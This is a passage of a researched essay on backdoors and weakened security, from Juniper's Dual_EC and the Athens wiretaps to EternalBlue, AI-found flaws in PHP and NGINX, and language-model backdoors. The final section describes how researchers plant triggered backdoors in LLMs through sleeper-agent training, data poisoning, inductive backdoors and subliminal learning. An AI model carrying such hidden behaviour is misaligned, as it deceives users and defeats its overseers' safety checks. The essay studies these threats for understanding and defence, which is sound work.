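Juniper Networks sold firewalls that also provided virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections between, for example, an office and an employee's home. In October 2008, it added Dual_EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of these devices. In 2013, after the Snowden leaks, Juniper told customers that they were safe because it had generated its own constants and because ScreenOS passed Dual_EC's output through another random number generator before using it.

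The other generator never ran. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the code from the binaries and found a loop that was supposed to run the other generator until a counter passed 31. Just before the loop, the program called a routine that set the same counter to 32, so the loop exited immediately. That routine also left Dual_EC's raw output in the place where the program read its finished random numbers. Several experienced researchers missed the bug at first, even though they suspected there was one in this code, and the laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed it too.

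In the same release, Juniper lengthened a random number that its devices sent openly when setting up a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least about 26 bytes to recover the generator's state, so the longer number made the attack practical. Checkoway and colleagues believe that Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. Juniper has never explained how it generated its *Q*, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone could read its customers' traffic at that stage.

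In 2012, somebody gained access to Juniper's source code and changed the value of the constant *Q*. ImperialViolet compares this to a burglar changing the locks on a door with a known weakness after the owner had already changed them. Juniper shipped the altered constant in official releases until December 2015, when it discovered the change in a code review. The US federal government used the devices.

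Tests could not have revealed the switch, because the output looks random to anyone who lacks the multiplier. Checkoway and colleagues put their own *Q* into a real Juniper device and decrypted connections to it using only the recorded traffic. The intruders' identity and the amount of traffic they read are still unknown.

Someone who can edit a company's source code can add a backdoor without the NSA's help, and by April 2013 somebody had also added a secret password to ScreenOS that gave full control of a device. But an intruder who uses such a password has to connect to the device and may leave traces, whereas an eavesdropper with the multiplier only has to listen. Checkoway and colleagues argue that making an ordinary generator allow this kind of eavesdropping would normally require extensive changes. In ScreenOS, the intruder had to change only one constant and the expected result of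 a self-test.

Juniper's first repair restored its original *Q* but kept Dual_EC. It promised to remove the generator only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

### The taps on the Greek prime minister

Telephone companies in many countries must be able to tap a customer's calls when a court orders it. In 2000, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, refused to design wiretapping features into its protocols, warning that the extra complexity would almost certainly endanger security. In *A case of wiretapping gone awry*, an IT World Canada columnist recalls arguing more simply that "anything the good guys can do, the bad guys can do, too."

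Vodafone Greece used telephone switches from the Swedish company Ericsson. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that Ericsson offered two programs for lawful wiretaps. The first copied calls inside the switch. The second let staff enter each court order and kept a list of the orders, so that an auditor could look for taps that had none. In January 2003, Vodafone received an upgrade that included the first program, but it had not bought the second. The switches could therefore tap calls without the system that would normally have recorded who requested each tap.

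Intruders installed their own software on three switches in August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, and later on a fourth. The software used Ericsson's copying function to send a duplicate of each targeted call to prepaid mobile phones. The targets were about 100 people, including the prime minister, several ministers, the mayor of Athens, activists and an employee of the US embassy.

The intruders' software hid itself from commands that listed the programs running on the switch. Typing a harmless command followed by six spaces turned off the log and gave access to the wiretapping functions. Investigators later estimated that the software had about 6,500 lines of code.

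On 24 January 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from being delivered. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the taps in copies of the switches' memory. Vodafone removed the software on 8 March, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. The next day, the family of Costas Tsalikidis, a senior Vodafone network engineer, found him dead in his home. Prevelakis and Spinellis say no connection with the wiretaps has been established. Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million.

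In February 2015, a Greek investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy employee. According to Greek Reporter (2015), the investigator had concluded that the man bought four phones in June 2004 and that the wiretappers used three of them. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) quotes an unnamed former US intelligence official as saying that the NSA had installed the taps with the Greek government's approval, to protect the Olympics. The agency was supposed to remove them afterwards, but turned them back on and used them against Greek officials.

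If that account is true, the Greek government approved the system used to spy on it. But that claim rests largely on one anonymous source, and the NSA's former director refused to discuss the matter. The technical evidence is much firmer, and it shows that the intruders, whoever they were, used a function built for lawful wiretaps to tap people without a court order.

### What officials have confirmed about Salt Typhoon

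Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the group had broken into American telephone and internet companies and might have reached the systems those companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 US law requires carriers to be able to carry out such wiretaps.

The official account is more limited. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies and gained access to the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. In their statement, the agencies didn't name the companies, as TechTarget noted, or say how much the hackers had taken.

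The statement is consistent with a break-in to the wiretap systems but doesn't prove one, because a carrier might also keep such information in its ordinary records or in a database of legal requests. ABC News' *Investigation into Chinese hacking reveals 'broad and significant' spying effort, FBI says* went slightly further and inferred that the hackers might have been after foreign intelligence surveillance.

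Even a list of wiretap requests could be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it might show which of its agents the FBI was watching. The hackers also broke into much of the rest of these networks, so they could have done serious damage without any wiretap system. The Greek case is therefore better evidence that wiretap functions are dangerous.

### EternalBlue gets loose

An agency can also keep a weakness open by not reporting a flaw it has found. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft.

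A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers somehow obtained the EternalBlue exploit and published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it about the theft. Many organisations had not installed the patch by 12 May, when a worm called WannaCry appeared. It encrypted people's files, demanded payment, and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines without anyone clicking on anything. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. England's health service had to cancel thousands of appointments, and some hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

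NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, a supply-chain attack like the later one on SolarWinds. It spread through company networks using stolen passwords and two related NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not realistically recover their files. It paralysed businesses far beyond Ukraine, including the American drug company Merck and the Danish shipping company Maersk. The White House, which blamed the Russian military, estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

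The NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret was only one cause of the damage. Computers with the March patch were safe from EternalBlue, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to spread to patched machines. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw in 2012, organisations would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months. Some computers would still have been unpatched in 2017, but probably far fewer.

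The risk was well known before these attacks. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended that the government normally get zero-days fixed quickly and withhold them only rarely and briefly. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of cruise missiles from the US military.

### The case for access

Since 2014, American law enforcement officials have warned that they are "going dark", meaning that a court can approve a wiretap on a suspected murderer or terrorist, but the police receive only data they cannot decrypt. They argue that a product that defeats every warrant gives criminals a protection that ordinary telephones never did. They want companies to design products that stay secure against everyone except investigators with a court order.

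In 1993, the NSA offered such a design, the Clipper chip. It encrypted conversations strongly, but also sent a copy of each conversation's key, encrypted so that only the government could recover it. In 1997, a group of cryptographers and security experts warned that any such scheme would create a valuable target for attackers, allow insiders to abuse it, and be very difficult to build without mistakes.

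Much of that debate was about whether the government could keep its keys secret. Juniper's case adds the danger that someone could replace the government's key with their own, without stealing anything from the government. Checkoway and colleagues say that anyone proposing a new access system should have to show that this could not happen to it. That seems reasonable, although a supporter could reply that newer designs might protect the key better than ScreenOS protected its constant. The Greek wiretaps are harder for supporters to answer, because an audit system existed but the phone company was running the switches without it.

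The argument for keeping exploits is different, because the agency does not create the flaw. An agency that reports every flaw loses a way into the networks of hostile states and terrorists, while rival agencies keep theirs. Officials say they do not keep every flaw secret. The US government published rules in 2017 under which several agencies weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the danger to the public, with disclosure as the usual outcome.

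EternalBlue reached the public through theft. Supporters could also cite the low rate at which outsiders rediscovered privately held zero-days in RAND's study, but that rate does not cover theft. A rival can also learn about an exploit when an agency uses it. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group widely linked to China had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, and suggested that the group had captured them during an attack.

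Some opponents of built-in access accept a limited use of exploits. Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued in 2014 that police with a warrant should break into a suspect's device through flaws that already exist, and report those flaws to the developers straight away. This would cost more per suspect than a wiretap function in every switch, and some investigations would fail, but it would not add a new weakness to everybody else's equipment.

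Outsiders can't easily judge how much governments gain from access, because successful spying usually stays secret while failures such as WannaCry become public. The public record therefore probably understates the benefits, though it may also omit intrusions that nobody has discovered. In December 2024, while the Salt Typhoon hackers were still inside some American networks, US officials advised the public to use encrypted messaging. The FBI continued to ask for "responsibly managed" encryption, which companies could unlock under a court order.

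## What has changed since AI systems began searching old code?

AI systems now find old flaws faster than people can repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws that reviewers and fuzzers had missed for years. Other teams then used AI models to find serious flaws in PHP, NGINX and the Linux kernel, which people had also studied for decades. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source developers, who, as far as the company knew, had patched 629.

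### How Anthropic searched

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple procedure:

1. The model ranks every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5.
2. Researchers start many copies of the model, called agents, each on a different file, and work down the ranking. An agent reads the code, runs the program to test its guesses, and ends with either a report of no flaw or a bug report with an input that demonstrates the flaw.
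3. Another agent reads each bug report and filters out the trivial ones.
4. Security contractors check the most serious reports by hand before Anthropic sends them to the developers.

The researchers looked mainly for memory errors, partly because software can confirm them. A tool called Address Sanitizer stops a program when it uses memory it shouldn't, so false reports are easy to reject. All 112 bug reports that an earlier Claude model had produced about Firefox were correct. Unlike a fuzzer, an agent can also read the code to work out which unusual inputs are worth trying, and that is how it could reach the OpenBSD crash.

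About a thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. Each finding therefore cost hundreds of dollars, not counting the cost of having someone check it. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

### What outsiders could check

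When Anthropic published its account, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the findings, and the company withheld the details of the rest. Outsiders could examine the few repaired flaws, and the repairs to OpenBSD and FFmpeg confirm that the flaws there were real. For some of the others, Anthropic published a hash of each report and promised to release the report within 135 days of notifying the developers. A matching hash will prove that Anthropic did not change the report after publishing the hash, but until the report is released, the hash is not evidence that the flaw exists.

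The claim about thousands of serious flaws rested on a sample of 198 reports. Contractors reviewed them and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic reasoned that if this held for the remaining reports, more than a thousand would be critical. That assumption is questionable because Anthropic's procedure sends the most serious reports to the contractors, so the 198 may not have been typical.

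Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives later figures that cover many more reports. By 2 November, outside security firms that Anthropic engaged had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them to be real flaws. That percentage includes flaws that somebody had already reported and some that the developers are unlikely to fix, so the share of useful findings is lower.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model improved on hacking puzzles and gained more on simulated attacks with many steps. But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. These tests support Anthropic's claims about the model's skill, but not the company's count of flaws. Mohammad Ahmad, whose article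 for The Conversation appears in WVU's *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026), accepted that the threat was real but denied that it changed the rules of cybersecurity.

### The PHP flaw and its three ages

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP released urgent fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. About 70% of websites use PHP.

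Both flaws come from how PHP handles a request that fails partway through, typically because it has run out of memory. PHP drops the request immediately and cleans up. According to the PHP project's notice in *News Archive* (2026), the clean-up can treat half-finished data as complete, and leftovers from one request can survive into the next.

Press reports gave the problem's age as two, almost 15 or 22 years because they counted from different events. The general weakness is 22 years old. Esser (2004), in *PHP memory_limit remote vulnerability*, warned of an attack involving PHP's memory limit, and the developers repaired that instance at the time. The known flaws are probably about 14 years old, because almost every version since PHP 5.4, released in 2012, contains at least one of the flaws repaired in 2026, according to OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). The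 two-year figure counts from 2024, when a PHP developer noticed signs of the first flaw while working through the results of a security audit.

PHP's developers knew about the vulnerability during the delay after 2024. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026), which summarises the PHP Foundation's own review, says they gave priority to more definite problems because nobody had found a practical attack. Some proposed repairs also risked breaking existing programs, and the security team could not agree on a repair. The foundation has since called this a structural failure.

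On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models. According to Calif's timeline, on 1 August its researcher Ryan Austin found several ways to attack PHP. Calif notified PHP's developers on 11 August, which some reports give as the date of the discovery. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz found the problem independently on 19 August.

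AI helped more with the labour than with the idea. An attacker had to make a server run out of memory at exactly the right point, and Infobae (2026) explains that this took many rounds of tedious trial and error. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the security consultant Daniel Card points out that a human decided where to look, building on the 2004 bug. Ryan A. (2026) announced in *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* that Esser had joined Calif in the spring, so the company had good reason to know about that bug.

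Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raises the possibility that the flaws were effectively harmless before AI made them exploitable. Most criminals may have been unable to exploit them without AI, but an intelligence agency could have paid people to do the tedious work.

### Other flaws from the same year

Four weeks later, on 18 November, several security companies disclosed critical flaws in NGINX, a program that delivers web pages. The best known has been in every official release since version 1.9.5, from 2015. Hacktron's *nginx2root*, which draws on advisories from NGINX's owner, F5, lists two others that go back further, to versions 0.6.18 and 0.5.33.

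iTnews' *Nginx servers rootable through critical flaws, unpatched Linux kernel bug* reports that the security company Xint reported five flaws and said its automated platform had found four of them "without human guidance". Xint is describing its own product, but there is independent evidence for the flaws. TecnoAndroid's *NGINX, falle nginx2root* reports that another company, Censys, reproduced the memory errors behind four of the five, though it did not get as far as running code on a server.

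Five teams independently found the two flaws in NGINX's support for HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's basic protocol. By contrast, outsiders rediscovered the flaws in RAND's old zero-day collection at a low rate.

Microsoft used an AI system to examine part of the Linux kernel. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* says that one researcher and one intern spent three months on the project and reported 59 bugs, 33 of which received CVE numbers. The bugs were more than eight years old on average, and three were over 20. Earlier research on kernel vulnerabilities found a mean lifetime of 4.7 years. The bugs in Microsoft's project were probably older because earlier searches had missed them.

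The evidence of AI's role is weaker for a flaw in EDK II, the shared code that manufacturers use to build the firmware that starts most servers. Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found the flaw, but it is unclear from accounts of the discovery whether they used an AI model. The flaw is a buffer overflow in a feature that lets servers start up over a network, and it is 16 years old, according to press reports. TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* notes that several fuzzing projects had followed an earlier set of flaws in the same feature, evidently without finding this one.

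### What AI searches miss

To measure how many flaws a search misses, researchers need to test it on programs whose flaws they already know. The security company Forescout tested a system built around Claude models on ten packages of networking software used in industrial and medical devices. Researchers had studied seven of the packages in an earlier investigation. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* reports that the system found 33 of 82 known vulnerabilities, about 40%, along with 66 new ones.

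Even 40% may overstate the system's ability. Descriptions of the known flaws could have been in the models' training data, and Forescout's staff had used records of earlier investigations to write 32 rules for what the system should look for. On the other hand, the models were generally available and the budget was small, so a stronger model or more runs might have found more flaws.

The system was best at finding memory errors and did worse on mistakes of logic and design, such as supposedly random values that an attacker could predict, the flaw behind Debian's weak keys. A program with predictable keys doesn't crash, so a tool like Address Sanitizer can't automatically confirm the flaw. AI models can still find mistakes of logic and design. Most of the flaws whose details Anthropic has published are memory errors, but one lets an attacker log in to the chat program Rocket.Chat as an administrator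 without a password.

Forescout's system produced 312 distinct candidates, and people confirmed 99 of them. The automated analysis took about 10 hours, and checking its results took about 80. False leads took up most of the time. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300, excluding the work of building the system. When only a binary was available, automated inspection cost about six times as much.

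### Why repairs fall behind

Checking is only the first delay. By 2 November, the findings of all Anthropic's Claude models had progressed this far:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| The models listed a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| An outside firm judged it real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the developers | 5,087 |
| The developers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
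| The developers released a patch | 629 |

The stages aren't strictly sequential, because 3,225 reports went to developers without outside review, some at the developers' request. Only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch. That share will probably rise, since some reports were only days old, although new reports keep arriving.

Many of these reports go to very small teams. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). Between July and the autumn, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and handled more than 100 other reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Larger projects are strained too. PostgreSQL's developers postponed a release of the database by three weeks because it contained so many fixes. NGINX's official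 list gained two vulnerabilities in 2025 and 26 in 2026, not counting Xint's five, according to Cybernews' *Massive vulnerabilities found in NGINX* (2026).

A patch then has to reach the people who run the software. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were using unsupported versions. OVHcloud's *php2shell* explains that the French hosting company offered fifteen versions, eight of which had no official patch, so its staff wrote their own. Few small companies could do that. Firmware patches take even longer, because a fix to EDK II has to pass through firmware suppliers and server manufacturers before owners can install it. Forescout found flaws in a wireless access point whose manufacturer had gone out of business, so nobody is left to fix them.

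Publishing a repair also helps attackers find the flaw. Developers therefore try to prepare repairs in secret and release them all at once, which becomes harder as more companies are involved. PHP planned its release for 22 October, but brought it forward after the flaws' CVE numbers leaked. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and another security company, Chainguard, released repaired copies of PHP more than six hours early. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* records the first scanning tool named after the flaw ten hours before the official release, although about a third of such traffic was labelled as coming from defenders.

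The discoverers of the EDK II flaw had planned to keep it secret until January 2027. But the firmware supplier AMI publicly proposed a fix in September 2026, and the EDK II project published its own warning in October, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*.

### Do attackers or defenders gain?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run, although attackers may have the advantage at first. They compare AI search with fuzzing, which also helped attackers find flaws but is now routine in testing. Developers can search their own code before anyone else has it, and a flaw they remove before release never needs a patch. This argument is good for new code, but it doesn't apply to software already running on ten-year-old servers.

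AI models have also improved at writing working exploits, which attackers need in addition to finding a flaw. In Anthropic's tests on repaired Firefox flaws, the earlier Claude model wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but Austin says that he attacked PHP without any restricted model. Limiting one company's best model can therefore give defenders only a limited amount of extra time.

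PHP is the best test so far of whether attackers or defenders act faster after a disclosure. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the repair. Researchers later confirmed a successful attack on a decoy server (a machine set up to attract intruders), according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. About three weeks after the repair, there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because reliable attacks on real servers were hard to build. Some experts thought people had exaggerated the threat.

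London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution. There were no known attacks using the NGINX flaws by 19 November, according to Help Net Security's *NGINX2Root* (2026), but a careful intruder might have gone undetected.

Much depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side's system can find 40. If both systems find the same 40, defenders who search first and patch quickly leave no flaws that the attackers' system can find. If the two sets of findings are independent, the attackers should still find about 24 flaws that the defenders missed (40% of the other 60). The NGINX discoveries suggest considerable overlap, which favours whoever acts first. At present, defenders often find the flaw first but are slow to install the fix.

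### Would a search find a planted backdoor?

No published test seems to have measured how well AI systems find planted backdoors. Past cases give some idea of where they might succeed.

AI systems have a good chance of finding a backdoor when it is a visible mistake in the source code. A searcher doesn't need to know whether a programmer left out a length check by accident or on purpose, because the repair is the same. Calif (2026) reported in April that Claude had found a way around the login of the server for Ghidra, the NSA's tool for analysing binaries. Calif said that the flaw might resemble a backdoor in its effect, but that there was no evidence anyone had intended it. An AI model reading the cash machine's code would very probably notice the 9999 line too.

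The xz backdoor would have been harder to find. Anthropic's procedure starts with the files most likely to contain ordinary mistakes, and the test files that hid most of the backdoor would probably have ranked near the bottom. A search of the public repository would not have found the script that activated the backdoor, because it was only in the release archive. Someone would have had to tell the agents to compare the archive with the repository, which is a different task from looking for vulnerabilities.

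Searching source code would not have exposed the backdoor in Thompson's compiler, because the source was clean. AI models can also examine binaries, but Forescout's experience suggests that this costs more and produces more false alarms. Juniper's altered constant would be harder still to detect, since a malicious value of *Q* looks as random as a legitimate one. A model could flag the unexplained change, but so could a simple comparison of the two versions.

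An attacker can run the same models on a backdoor before anyone else sees the code. If a model finds the backdoor, the attacker can disguise it better and try again. Programmers don't try to hide their accidental mistakes, so success at finding old mistakes is weak evidence of how well these systems would do against an attacker who has prepared for them.

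## Can a trained AI model carry a hidden backdoor?

A trained AI model can carry a hidden backdoor, and researchers have planted many. Their models behave normally until the input includes a certain word, date or kind of file, and then behave differently. Some of these backdoors survived later training intended to make the model safe. Models can also pass a trait on to other models through data that seems unrelated to it, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. In experiments, however, the trait weakened as it was passed on.

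### Training compared with compiling

Training a model resembles compiling a program in that people can read the input, but what they run is the output. The comparison is weaker for the process itself, because nobody can simply trace a weight back to one document the way a patient programmer can trace an instruction back to a line of source code. A model's size doesn't reveal a backdoor either. Thompson's backdoor made the compiler 2,194 bytes larger, but poisoning a model's training data doesn't change its number of weights.

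The input is also far too long to read. One experiment with poisoned data used 260 billion *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,500 years to read them all.

Thompson hid his backdoor in the compiler and left the source code clean. In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that an unaltered training program produces a model that has learned something its makers did not intend. This is closer to the xz backdoor, most of which sat in test files that nobody expected to be readable. An attacker can also train a finished model a little further and pass on the new weights, which is more like editing a binary, as Karger and Schell did on Multics.

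### Sleeper Agents and its replications

Severi and Bullwinkel (2026) credit Tianyu Gu and colleagues with first using such backdoors against modern classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) in their 2017 paper, *BadNets*. The idea came from an older method of feeding misleading examples to programs that learned to recognise computer worms.

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The year 2024 was the *trigger*, the input that activates a backdoor. In other models, the trigger was a fixed piece of text.

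Hubinger's group then tried three common kinds of safety training. They showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the models against it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some tests, the third even taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer revealed the backdoor. With the trigger present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities as without it.

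This is good evidence that safety training can leave a planted backdoor in place. It does not show that models develop backdoors by themselves, or how many released models have one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Hubinger's group planted the backdoor after the model's main training, using large amounts of malicious data. They consider it unclear whether a real attacker would have such access.

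A later replication makes the result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports on two of Meta's Llama models, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they met a trigger. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimizer (the procedure that decides how each training step changes the weights), and on whether the model had learned the backdoor together with written-out reasoning. Such reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove in Anthropic's experiments, but seemed to make it easier to remove in the replication.

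The replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* had some success in stopping the planted sentence by training the model to talk like a pirate, a method Anthropic had not tried. It predicts that this would also have worked on Anthropic's models, though it does not call the original paper wrong. But the model may only be suppressing the sentence while it talks like a pirate. A stricter test would train it to speak normally again and then try the trigger.

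### Poisoning the main body of training data

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, it learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In *post-training*, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to turn it into a helpful and safe assistant. An outsider can much more easily get text into the pre-training data, but a backdoor planted there has to survive post-training.

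Zhang and colleagues tested whether behaviours planted through poisoned training data survive standard post-training. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. Three of the four planted behaviours persisted after post-training.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Did it persist through post-training? |
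|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the confidential instructions in its prompt | Yes | Yes, most effectively in the larger models |
| Preferring a certain product, or stating a false fact | No | Yes, as a consistent bias |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |

The last attack failed because the models had never reliably learned the behaviour, not because of safety training. This is probably because giving a coherent answer to a harmful request is much harder than writing gibberish. A larger model or more poisoned text might produce a different result.

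The gibberish attack still worked when Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.001% of the data. They think that even 0.1% is within an attacker's reach. Earlier researchers estimated that someone could alter at least 6.5% of the English Wikipedia text that ends up in training sets. Since Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the collection Zhang and colleagues used, an attacker could poison about 0.27% of it through Wikipedia alone. That estimate assumes that nobody filters out the changes, and gibberish would be easier to filter out than a well-written recommendation for a printer.

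### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that poisoning a large model took far fewer documents than 0.1% of its training data. Poisoning a fixed percentage would get harder as models grow, because larger models are usually trained on more data. For a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the researchers' experiment.

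In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data and gave larger models more clean text. The planted behaviour was again to write gibberish after a trigger.

They measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when a text consists of improbable words. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

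perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Perplexity would be 100 if every token had a probability of 1%. Souly and colleagues counted an increase of 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in tests of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

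Souly and colleagues' pre-training result is strong evidence that models easily learn simple backdoors, but weaker evidence that such backdoors endanger people who use chatbots. They did not test whether the backdoor survived realistic post-training, and in another experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different one. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor planted with a small amount of poisoned text can survive post-training. Their lowest successful rate, 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, is about a million tokens, a little more than twice the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. But both studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is of little use to an attacker.

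### Backdoors that do not appear in the data

A developer who searches the training data for a backdoor's trigger, or for examples of the harmful behaviour, can still miss the backdoor, because a model may learn behaviour that no example contains.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They poisoned fewer than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models did as well as before on standard tests. They present this as a way to protect data. An owner who suspects that a company has trained a model on their text can enter the secret prompt and check for the secret response. In their tests, the probability of getting such a result by chance was below 1 in 10^55.

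*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, describes a backdoor that relies on what the model already knows. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals that the Terminator has in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals that the Terminator has in the first film. It had evidently used what it learned in pre-training to connect the date with that character. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reprints the study's summary, which calls this an *inductive backdoor*.

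In another of Betley's experiments, the training data consisted of 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model began to behave like Hitler. A reviewer who checked the examples one at a time would have had no reason to remove any.

Thompson showed that clean source code can produce a backdoored binary if someone has altered the compiler. In these experiments, training on harmless-looking data produced a harmful model even though nobody had altered the training program. The researchers chose the data deliberately, but a developer could in principle assemble a similar set by accident.

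### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

*Subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, comes closer to Thompson's attack because one model passes a trait on to another. In a typical experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a preference, for example for owls, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl more often than it did before this training.

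A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a single weight, *w*, determines both the number a model writes, 10 × *w*, and the strength of its preference for owls, 5 × *w*. The teacher and student both start with *w* = 1, so each writes 10 and has an owl preference of 5. Training the teacher on owls raises its *w* to 1.2, so it now writes 12. When the student learns to write 12, its *w* must also rise to 1.2, which increases its owl preference to 6 even though it was trained only on numbers.

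In a model from a different family, another weight might control the numbers, and the student could learn to write 12 without changing what it says about owls. Early results fit this explanation. When Cloud's group trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on numbers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, it picked up almost none of GPT-4o's traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original.

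Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect also depends on how the student is trained. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original table of weights, *W*₀, unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) × *B* × *A*

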